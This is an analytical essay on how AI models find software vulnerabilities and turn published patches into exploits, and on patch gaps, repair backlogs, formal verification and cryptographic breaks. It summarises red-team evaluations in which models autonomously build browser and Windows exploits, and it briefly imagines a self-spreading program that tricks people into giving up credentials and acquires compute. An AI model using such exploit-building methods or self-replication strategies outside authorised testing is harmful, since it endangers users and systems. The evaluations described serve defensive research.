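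If the students had stopped at 300 because their searches were finding little more, they would have missed at least 700 flaws. They found these by changing how they searched, not because the kernel had become less secure. Saxe compares this to catching three times as many fish in the same lake after changing gear.

A stronger model had a similar effect. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single November run of the company's cyber model that found and confirmed 948 vulnerabilities through which an ordinary user could take full control of a Linux computer. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per vulnerability. With the same supporting software, an earlier model had produced working exploits for only 166, according to InternetUA.

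These kernel counts can't simply be added together, because the searches may have found many of the same flaws. Raw AI findings also include mistakes and repeats. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme for open-source software, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and reassess its severity before reporting it.

Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were publicly discussing a third of the flaws in OpenAI's run. If OpenAI's search was independent of other people's and those discussions had begun first, other people had found only about a third of the kernel's flaws of this kind. If both searches tended to miss the same flaws, the true share would be smaller. A third is still much more than the 5.7% a year in the RAND study. The two figures measure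 different things, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people with similar AI tools find similar flaws. Stenberg agrees, writing that if curl had not asked Anthropic for a scan, someone else would probably have found and reported the same problems.

Greater overlap would help defenders who search first, because their fixes would remove flaws that attackers were about to find. It would also make unusual tools more valuable. Once every defender has run the popular models, the remaining flaws are the ones those models miss, and an attacker with a different method would have almost no competition in finding them. A trader who reasons differently from the crowd has a similar advantage.

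### What would settle the question

The discoveries of 2026 show that programs, even those experts had checked for years, contained far more flaws than earlier counts suggested, but they do not show that any large program is close to running out. In curl, individual tools stopped finding new flaws, but the project confirmed more vulnerabilities in the autumn than in the spring. The Firefox and Linux totals rose mostly when someone used a better model or workflow, so they reflect the tools more than the number of flaws left.

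Saxe is therefore right that finding no flaws does little to prove that none remain, and curl provided a counterexample within days. Mozilla's larger claim remains open. The surge in discoveries could still match the first month of the stock-and-flow table and be followed by a long decline. Nobody can recognise that decline while the tools are improving, because each improvement starts a new surge.

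The ages of newly found flaws would be better evidence than their number. If the old supply is running out, searches should find fewer and fewer flaws in code that has not changed for years, as Ozment and Schechter found in OpenBSD. The curl project records the version in which each flaw first appeared. According to *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, at the end of 2024 its typical vulnerability had existed for 2,583 days, or about seven years, before developers fixed it. For the 21 newest entries in September 2026, the median was a little over three years. Seven of them first appeared in version 8.13.0, released in April 2025, or later.

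That fall is consistent with a shrinking supply of old flaws, but it would also occur if developers were adding more new ones, or if AI tools searched recent code more thoroughly. The number of old flaws found would also have to fall before we could conclude that the supply is shrinking, and it has not done so yet. Curl published all 21 vulnerabilities in less than three months, and 14 of them had been in its code since before April 2025. In the 17 months before May 2026, it had published only about 27 vulnerabilities of any age. The seven recent ones show that new flaws still get through, although AI tools now review proposed changes to curl before its developers accept them.

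A controlled test could help show whether a program is running out of flaws or the tools are failing to find them. Researchers could search one version of a program repeatedly with the same model and budget, making no changes except to fix the flaws they found. The number of new findings should fall, which would show how many flaws that model can detect. They could then repeat the search with successively newer models. If each model found fewer flaws than the last, and those flaws were harder to exploit, that would be evidence that the supply was running out. If a newer model found many more, that would mean the earlier model had missed them. Several independent teams would have to take part, using the same fixed standard for severity.

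The most relevant data would come from real attacks. Each time investigators discover that an attack used a previously unknown vulnerability, they could check whether defenders' tools had already found it or could find it when run on the same code. If the tools usually succeeded, defenders would be searching in the right places, even if they never ran out of flaws to fix. If the tools rarely succeeded, thousands of fixes might have left attackers' best exploits working. This evidence will always be incomplete, because investigators see only the attacks that someone has noticed.

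## How a fix helps the attacker

Many attackers exploit flaws that developers have already fixed, on computers that have not yet received the fix. The fix helps them find the flaw, because they can compare the versions of the program before and after the fix, see what changed, and work out what was wrong with the old one.

Publishing a fix protects people who install it but can endanger people who don't, because it may reveal the flaw to attackers who didn't know about it. This makes software repair a responsive problem, even though each fix permanently removes a flaw from the copies that receive it.

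The patch gap is the time between when outsiders can see a fix and when users receive it. Attackers used to need most of that time to build an exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

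### From discovery to an installed update

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) divides the life of a flaw in its Chrome browser into five stages. Someone finds it, the security team checks the report and judges how serious the flaw is, a developer writes a fix, Google releases an update, and the user restarts the browser, which applies the update.

The first stage can take years. Google's AI tools found one flaw that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Checking a report used to take an expert from five minutes to half an hour or more, so checking thousands took a lot of expert time. Writing a fix also means writing tests for every type of device Chrome runs on, and AI can save developers up to weeks of that work.

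Chrome and Firefox are largely open-source, so outsiders can usually see a fix as soon as developers add it to the shared code. The fix may then wait weeks for a release. The median wait was 19 days for the Firefox fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. Mozilla tries to make its security fixes inconspicuous by describing them as ordinary improvements, and it normally keeps the detailed bug reports private for several months after release.

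Outsiders first see a fix to closed-source software such as Windows when the update ships, but users don't all get it at once. Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a customer's computers, and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

### Epoch AI's experiment

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, a model from the company Z.ai that anyone can download and run, could build exploits within the gap. Ament, Edelman and Barry describe the results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026).

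For each version of Firefox, the model had the browser, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of release. Epoch told it to look for fixes that had not yet reached users. It then chose the flaws and worked without help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Its task was to build a web page that would steal a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. An attacker could use such a page to take saved passwords.

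GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Epoch allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Each version was current for 6.7 days on average, so an attacker who needed the full 48 hours would still have had more than four days before the next version came out.

Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary trials and building a realistic test environment. The $1,000 is the cost of attacking one more version with a set-up that already works. It matters most for a persistent attacker, who can reuse the set-up every time Mozilla publishes new fixes.

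On the most recent versions of Firefox, the published fixes led the model to flaws that gave it only limited control of the browser, and Firefox's other protections still kept it away from the visitor's files. The model got past those protections using a second, unpublished flaw, which it found again in every attempt. Epoch reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October.

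Those attacks therefore do not isolate the effect of published fixes. Epoch expects the October fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but whether they would work against Firefox 159 is unknown. The model found the second flaw so reliably that defenders could presumably have found it first by running the same model.

A similar effort against Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. They also say they make no claim about how open models will affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

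### Fixes without source code

Keeping source code secret offers less protection than it used to. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave 21 fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, to Claude Mythos Preview. The model had the compiled program before and after each fix, some automatic analysis of the differences, and Microsoft's short public notices, but no source code. It triggered 18 of the flaws and built complete exploits for eight, for an average of about $2,000 each. All eight were ready before Microsoft's automatic service would have delivered the fixes to any computer.

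Microsoft had judged 14 of the 21 flaws less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos triggered 13 of these and turned one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely" into a full exploit. Organisations that use such ratings to decide which fixes can wait may be relying on estimates of which flaws human experts would find worth exploiting.

The same model built exploits for eight of 18 Firefox fixes in about 12 hours. It finished the first in less than an hour, 18 days before the release containing that fix. But these exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine running on its own, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits help only someone who can already run programs on the computer. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

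In the June test, no other Claude model built a working Windows exploit. That kind of restriction may not last, since recent open models match closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Real attackers sometimes move this fast too. Digital Today reports that attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, 20 hours after it was disclosed, and a flaw in another program, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. These times alone don't show that the attackers used AI.

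### How long users stay exposed

Suppose a fix becomes visible on day 0 and ships on day 7, and every three days after that, half of the remaining users update. An attacker who has an exploit on day 2 can use it against every user for five days. It still works against half of them on day 10, a quarter on day 13, and about 3% on day 22.

One way to compare schedules is to count the days an average user spends on the old version while a working exploit exists. This example has five such days before the release. The average user then takes about 4.3 more days (3 ÷ ln 2) to update, for a total of about 9.3. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

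| Situation | Exploit ready | Fix ships | Half of remaining users update every | Average days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | Day 2 | Day 7 | 3 days | 9.3 |
| Slow attacker | Day 30 | Day 7 | 3 days | 0.02 |
| Instant exploit | Day 0 | Day 7 | 3 days | 11.3 |
| Fix ships at once | Day 2 | Day 0 | 3 days | 2.7 |
| Users update faster | Day 2 | Day 7 | 1 day | 6.4 |
| Fix ships at once and users update faster | Day 2 | Day 0 | 1 day | 0.4 |
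| Slow equipment | Day 2 | Day 7 | 30 days | 48.3 |

When an exploit took a month to build, waiting a week to release the fix did little harm, because nearly everyone had updated by the time the exploit was ready. Cutting that month to two days multiplies the exposure by more than 400. Further speed helps the attacker little, because even an instant exploit would give them only two more days. The rest of the exposure depends on how quickly defenders release the fix and users install it.

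### The repair backlog

All these schedules start with a fix, and many flaws don't have one yet. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic and its partners use AI to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its searches of open-source programs. By 2 November they stood as follows:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
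| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them. On 22 May the figure was 6%, or 97 out of 1,596, according to totals that Coopersmith quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The share doubled, but the number of unfixed flaws tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

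The backlog of real flaws is probably somewhat smaller than this suggests. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, and says some may be false alarms. Maintainers may also decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Some reports are recent, so maintainers have had little time to respond.

The security firm VulnCheck gives a much lower count of fixes. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, and only 15 of those were new since September. But the ledger was already well below Anthropic's published total in September, when VulnCheck found 202 fixes in it and the total was 421. The ledger covers only 7,349 findings and omits most details until the period for private repairs ends, which may explain part of the difference.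 The 217 is best treated as a minimum, and outsiders can't yet check all of the 629.

VulnCheck also takes the rise in entries marked as duplicates, from two to 1,670 in two months, as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the rise reflects Anthropic's record-keeping more than discoveries by others. Most reassuringly, VulnCheck found that attackers are known to have used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic.

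Human labor limits how quickly vulnerabilities can be reported and fixed. Anthropic says human review limits how many findings it can report. In an update from May, quoted by longform.social, it said several maintainers were "severely capacity constrained" and some had asked it to slow down. Sending unchecked reports relieves Anthropic's reviewers but gives maintainers more to check. Most of the unchecked reports that curl's developers received, for example, did not describe vulnerabilities.

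Delaying a fix is also riskier than it used to be. People who report a flaw customarily give the developer up to 90 days to fix it before they make it public. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this custom is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to have found the flaw. That assumption is a poor one if attackers and defenders search with similar models.

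### Faster releases

Browser makers have responded mainly by releasing updates more often. Chrome's patch gap fell from 35 days to 15 when Google moved to fortnightly security updates, and weekly updates followed in 2023, according to BetaNews' *Google is switching to weekly Chrome updates to boost security*. Google said weekly updates would deliver fixes 3.5 days sooner on average. This matches the expected saving, since a fix that is ready at a random time waits an average of seven days for a fortnightly release and 3.5 for a weekly one. Google is now testing two security updates a week, which would save less than two more days on average.

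Mozilla began updating Firefox weekly in May 2026. Meehan explains in *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151* (2026) that finished fixes had been waiting weeks to ship. Firefox and Chrome then shortened the cycle for their main releases from four weeks to two. Firefox made the change on 1 September, according to Mozilla's *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026), and Chrome a week later, according to Mason and Ravichandran's *Fresher features, faster fixes* (2026). All six Firefox versions that Epoch's model defeated came out after this change.

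Releases can be much faster in an emergency. When contestants at a hacking competition demonstrated two Firefox exploits in 2025, Mozilla shipped fixes within 11 hours of the second, compared with 21 hours the year before, according to its *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q2* (2025). That is an hour less than the fastest of Epoch's exploits took, though Mozilla would struggle to treat hundreds of fixes a month as emergencies.

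### Private fixes

Epoch recommends keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, and not publishing several at once if an attacker could combine them. In the worked example, keeping a fix hidden until its release reduces the average exposure from 9.3 days to 2.7. Secrecy can't reduce it further, because attackers can start comparing the old and new versions as soon as the update is out.

Open-source projects may struggle to keep a flaw secret, since many volunteers discuss and test changes in public. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that one maintainer used AI agents to find an exploit from only a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public fix. KIberblick mentions a maintainer of the programming language OCaml whose proposed security fix drew a scan after ten minutes. A warning shared before the fix is ready may therefore reveal nearly as much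 as the fix would.

### Patches written by AI

AI can also help write the repairs. Google's models now draft fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities, a second model criticises the drafts, and a developer reviews the result. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 main releases combined. OpenAI also sent Mozilla suggested fixes with its reports of the 81 flaws its model found in Firefox, according to EconoTimes.

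Google has paid staff, extensive automated tests and direct control over its updates. A volunteer who maintains a small library may have none of these, but still has to understand a suggested fix before accepting it. This probably explains much of the difference between Chrome's record and the Glasswing backlog.

In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, April 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted Mozilla's optimism, writing that AI favours defenders if they can fix flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. The large browsers come close to meeting that condition, but much other software does not.

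### Delays that remain

AI shortens the work of finding flaws, checking reports, and writing and testing repairs. Google says it now takes one or two days to go from checking a report to releasing the update, so much of the remaining risk can come from the wait for users to restart Chrome. Engineers can shorten that wait too. On Apple computers, Chrome now restarts itself to install an update when it has no open windows, and Google is developing a way to replace parts of the browser while it runs.

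Some testing needs time as well as skill. Mozilla still checks each weekly update and releases it in stages, so that a serious fault reaches only some users before anyone notices it. A more capable tester might predict more of these faults, but nobody can observe how an update behaves on millions of different computers until they run it.

Owners add delays of their own. Companies test updates to make sure they won't crash important systems, and many fixes require downtime, as Axios notes in *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Google offers a version of Chrome that updates less often for businesses that can't keep up with two-week releases. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations could use AI to find and patch flaws without waiting for the software's makers. This would remove one delay, but they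 would still have to test their patches and find time to install them.

Old and specialised equipment is the hardest to update. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial controls and medical devices, which may allow changes only during fixed maintenance periods, depend on the manufacturer for new software, or have to run without interruption. Epoch is particularly worried about phones and home routers, whose updates often take weeks or months. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, believes AI could rewrite much of today's software within 18 months, but does not believe anyone could deploy the new versions in that time. Ellis concludes in *Dichotomies* (2026) that attackers are still more agile than defenders.

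Faster repair does little for such equipment. If half of the remaining devices update every 30 days, shipping the fix on day 0 instead of day 7 cuts the average exposure from 48 days to 41. Their owners would benefit more from software with fewer flaws. Xiao and colleagues recommend programming languages that prevent memory errors and protections that block whole categories of exploit. AI can also help catch flaws before release. In May 2026, Google's automatic checks of new code stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities before they reached Chrome's users, who therefore don't need to install fixes for them.

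## What proof can settle and what it leaves open

A medical device that rarely receives updates would be safest if its software had no flaws from the start. Searching for flaws cannot show that there are none, because people may miss them by using the wrong tool. A mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once, including ones nobody thought to look for. It is also the strongest candidate for a permanent solution to a security problem, because a theorem stays true however attackers respond.

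### How formal verification works

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The proof also relies on written assumptions, such as how the processor adds numbers. People write the proof in a proof assistant, software that checks every step. Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) explain in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* that such a proof can show that a program is free of an entire class of bugs.

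Suppose a program looks up a name in a long alphabetical list by repeatedly checking the middle of the part that is left. If that part runs from position a to b, the program calculates the middle position as m = (a + b) ÷ 2, rounded down. The specification requires that m never fall before a or after b.

Since a is no larger than b, a + b is between 2a and 2b, so half of it is between a and b. Rounding down cannot take it below a, because a is a whole number. This argument covers every possible list. In a common computer format, whole numbers go up to 2,147,483,647, which allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs of positions. Testing them all at a billion a second would take 73 years.

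The proof assumes that the computer adds correctly however large the numbers are, which is not true in that format. If a is 1.5 billion and b is 2 billion, the sum is too large to store. Many computers then wrap round to a negative number, so m comes out at about −397 million and the program tries to read a position outside the list. Calculating a + (b − a) ÷ 2 avoids the problem, because no step produces a number larger than b. A proof that accounted for the number format would fail for the original formula and succeed for this one.

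The specification is also too weak. A program that always answered m = a would satisfy it, but the search might never finish.

A reader can accept a machine-checked proof without trusting its author. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because a small, verified checker will reject it and the model can try again. Cohen's result that no detector can classify every program doesn't rule this out, since a prover is allowed to give up on some programs.

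### From 20 person-years to a few weeks

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of code. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about 23 lines of proof per line of code, and each person verified, on average, fewer than two lines of code per working day. Few organisations could afford to verify ordinary software this way.

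AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal verification takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and the startup Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from existing fuzz tests, each a small program that exercises part of a library, and turned each test's expected result into a specification.

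EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 tests. The proofs show that for every input under 64 megabytes, each test program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Fuzzing can try billions of inputs, but the number of possible inputs under that limit has more than 150 million digits.

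The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and the Linux operating system. It assumes that the program does one thing at a time, and it covers only the parts of a library that the tests use. Claude worked on the compiled program, the version a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

Most desktop computers have x86 processors instead, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the two companies believe is the first published proof to cover an entire x86 Linux program.

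OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that, while trying to prove the libraries safe, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Some of the proofs therefore apply only to repaired versions of the libraries. Claude found no proof for other tests, and Anthropic published the specifications so that others could try.

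A program can be proven never to crash and still do the wrong thing. For example, a decompression program could return an empty file for every input. OpenNET also reports a more demanding proof by Claude that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the compiled code that the messaging app Signal uses for encryption. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a Wired report that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities. The proofs failed when the researchers tried older versions of Signal with known flaws,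 which is useful evidence that the specification was strict enough to catch real mistakes.

### What the specification leaves out

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how an Anthropic engineer asked a Claude model to translate a company program into a formal language. The work took only a couple of short prompts and led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it does not yet establish whether the code is correct. A model that misunderstands what a program is for may produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

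In Saxe's hospital example, nobody can prove that the program follows the rule about who may see patients' records until someone writes the rule down. If the written rule includes nurse practitioners by mistake, a program proven to follow it will give them access.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that flaws of this kind break implicit rules and rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four methods of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. AI may therefore be able to suggest many of the missing rules, but someone at the hospital still has to say which are right.

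Programs also depend on other programs. Saxe points out that modern systems often span several organisations that do not share their code. A hospital that uses another company's login service can't verify that service, so its proof has to assume that the service identifies people correctly.

"Formally verified" can therefore describe very different guarantees. For this reason, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, takes little confidence from the label alone, despite being very optimistic about formal verification.

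### When a condition does not hold

A sound proof of the right property can fail to protect anyone if one of its conditions is false. Saxe's example is a program that downloads data from trusted websites and executes it as instructions. Suppose someone has proved that executing safe data can never reveal secrets, change protected files or give the data extra privileges. If an attacker breaks into one of the websites and replaces the data, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply because the data is no longer safe.

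The attacker can break into the least secure website that the verified program trusts, without touching the program itself. If the program trusts 20 websites, and each has an independent 1% chance of a break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in that year is about 18%.

The program's developers could make it check that data are safe before executing them, but a check simple enough to prove correct would probably reject some harmless data too. Alternatively, each publisher could sign its data with a secret key kept away from the website. A break-in at the website would then achieve nothing by itself, but the proof would depend on the publisher keeping the key secret and not signing anything harmful. The most thorough remedy would be to execute the data in a sealed-off part of the computer and prove that no data can affect anything outside it. This would remove the condition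 about websites, but it would also limit what legitimate data can do.

The 64-megabyte limit in Anthropic's proofs is easier to enforce, because a program that uses one of the libraries can refuse larger files.

### Clocks and chips

Some attacks use physical effects that the proof's model of the computer does not include. Suppose a login program checks a password letter by letter and stops at the first wrong one. It meets the specification that only the correct password gets someone in. But it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are right, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can work out the first letter, then the second, and so on. A password of eight lower-case letters then takes at most 208 guesses (8 × 26), instead of up to 209 billion (26⁸).

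Timing is a side channel, a way to learn a secret from the physical effects of a calculation. A stricter specification could require the program to take the same time for every password, but an attacker might then measure how much power the computer uses. Chips also have design faults, and stored data occasionally change by accident. A proof about a model of a processor applies to the chip only to the extent that the model matches it.

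The Signal proof does not cover side channels or key generation, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. An attacker who could predict the keys could read messages without breaking any of the verified code.

### The Binance theft

Attackers can also deceive the people who have legitimate access. In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto* (Betz, 2026). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) gives the company's account of how they did it.

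In June, an engineer who worked on Binance's wallet systems clicked on a malicious search ad and installed a fake version of a common software tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned who did what on the wallet team. In September, someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a genuine job site. A fake recruiter held the first interview and built trust by sharing a social media account with personal photos and videos. Near the end of the second interview, the engineer agreed to download a test assignment onto a work computer. The assignment contained new malware that the computer's security software did not detect.

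On 20 October the hackers used that computer to reach one of Binance's internal AI tools, and used the tool to take over the computers of the first engineer and a third colleague. The first engineer's computer held a token that let its holder deploy software. On 29 October the hackers used stolen credentials to deploy a malicious script, and Binance wallets holding several cryptocurrencies sent out the money within four minutes.

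A correct proof that Binance's systems accepted new software only from someone with a valid token would not have stopped the theft. Proof might have helped elsewhere. Binance could have used a verified barrier to isolate the job assignment from the rest of the computer. It could also have limited how much money could leave the wallets in an hour without approval from several people, and proved that the software enforced the limit. That would have capped the loss, but only if someone had thought of the rule beforehand.

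Binance's account doesn't rule out an ordinary software flaw, which the hackers may have needed to misuse the AI tool. But they got in through deception, and they needed to succeed only once. Binance said publicly that it had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year.

Saxe imagines a self-copying program that exploits no software flaws. It would persuade people to give it their passwords and card details, use those to get more computing power, and make more copies of itself. How far it spread would depend on how people responded, what controls were in place and how much computing power it could get.

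### A cipher that no intelligence can break

In cryptography, a proof can sometimes rule out success even by an attacker with unlimited intelligence and computing power. The standard example is the one-time pad, for which the mathematician Claude Shannon published a proof in 1949.

Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the four-digit code 7305. They have already met and agreed on a random four-digit key, 4821. Alice adds the key to the code one digit at a time and keeps only the last digit of each sum, which gives 1126. Bob subtracts the key in the same way and recovers 7305.

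An eavesdropper who intercepts 1126 learns nothing about the code, however intelligent they are. If the code were 0000, the key would be 1126, and if it were 9999, the key would be 2237. Each of the 10,000 possible codes matches exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. Trying every key would only produce a list of every possible code, with no reason to prefer one to another.

The proof holds only if the key is completely random, secret, as long as the message and never used again. If Alice reuses 4821 to send a second code, 2950, the eavesdropper sees 6771. Subtracting the two intercepted numbers digit by digit gives 5455, which is also the difference between the two codes. Anyone who later learns one code can work out the other.

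The guarantee covers only secrecy. The eavesdropper still knows that Alice sent Bob four digits and could alter one of them on the way. The one-time pad is also inconvenient, because Alice and Bob have to exchange a fresh digit of key in secret for every digit they send.

### Ciphers that rest on hard problems

Nearly all other encryption reuses short keys. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key until a readable message appeared, so these schemes depend on making the search too long. A common key size is 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. But nobody has proved that attackers can't find a shortcut that avoids searching through them all.

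Designers often give a conditional proof instead, showing that anyone who could break their scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. The theorem is permanent, but it protects users only if the problem is hard. The evidence for that is mostly that capable people have tried to solve it and failed.

AI has weakened that kind of evidence. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new digital signature schemes that would resist quantum computers. A digital signature proves who sent a message or published a website. One candidate, HAWK, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not a specialist in the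 field.

HAWK's security relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, being hard to solve. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK's lattice. Mythos found one, after one of the two agents that looked into the idea dismissed it as infeasible and the other made it work.

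For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. At a billion steps a second, that cuts the time from 585 years to less than five minutes, although real steps take longer. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and doubling the key size restores the intended security, but short keys were a large part of HAWK's appeal. The attack harmed no users, since nobody had deployed HAWK, and it does not affect the other candidates. People too have found serious weaknesses in such candidates, including one called SIKE that could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

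Anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running it and seeing whether it recovers a key. Mythos also found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. Mythos took a week to find that attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, because it needs far too much computation to run. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) suggests that machine-checked proofs can help, but notes that they are highly sensitive to the wording of the theorem. Experts often have to check that wording themselves.

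### The weaknesses announced in December

HAWK was only a candidate, but later discoveries concern cryptography already in use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two US government notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. In the other, the agency and two other federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if the attacks take a lot of resources or affect only some systems.

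In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed", and affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The weaknesses are also unrelated to Anthropic's recent papers on lattices.

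The companies did not name an algorithm, so outsiders can't yet judge how serious the weaknesses are. But a mathematical weakness is in one way worse than a software flaw, because no patch can remove it. Everyone who uses the scheme has to replace it or, in some cases, switch to longer keys. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Owners of old equipment will probably take much longer. Replacing an encryption scheme also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

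The new standards also rest on unproved assumptions. They are probably safer for now, since the models that found weaknesses elsewhere have presumably examined them too. But HAWK also relied on an assumption that nobody had broken until Mythos did. One precaution is to combine two schemes based on different mathematical problems, so that an attacker has to solve both.

A proof about software that uses encryption relies on these assumptions. If someone solved one of the mathematical problems that Signal's security depends on, the machine-checked proof would still be valid, but attackers might be able to read the messages.

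### A smaller target

Once a program is proved correct, attackers and defenders therefore have to look for flaws in its specification and assumptions, which can be much smaller than the program. A computer checks the proofs for Signal, which are about 6.5 million lines long. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, containing the specifications and a model of the processor. Someone reading carefully at 100 lines an hour could finish those in about seven weeks, and several independent teams could do the same.

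Much of that material is reusable. Once researchers have a good model of a processor, they can use it in proofs about every program that runs on the processor. A mistake in the model would undermine all of those proofs, but many people would also have a reason to look for it. A single firm's unverified program rarely gets that much attention.

Software also changes, and each new version needs a new proof. When a proof took 20 person-years, that alone made verification impractical for most programs. Now AI can write the program and the proof together. *Who watches the watchers* describes how ten AI agents built and verified a new program for the zlib format without human help.

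A more capable attacker may still be better at finding gaps in a specification. But defenders can use equally capable systems to look for the same gaps, and they have far less to examine than the whole program. After correcting a gap, defenders can often adapt the existing proofs, so they don't have to relearn everything else, unlike in the arms race over KataGo.

Attackers can still target the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. DeepMind verified Signal's encryption for one-to-one chats, but not its group chats or its phone apps. Someone who cannot break the encryption can try to get a message by taking over the phone, which displays it in plain text, or by posing as a friend and asking for it.

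## How large an advantage the more capable side keeps

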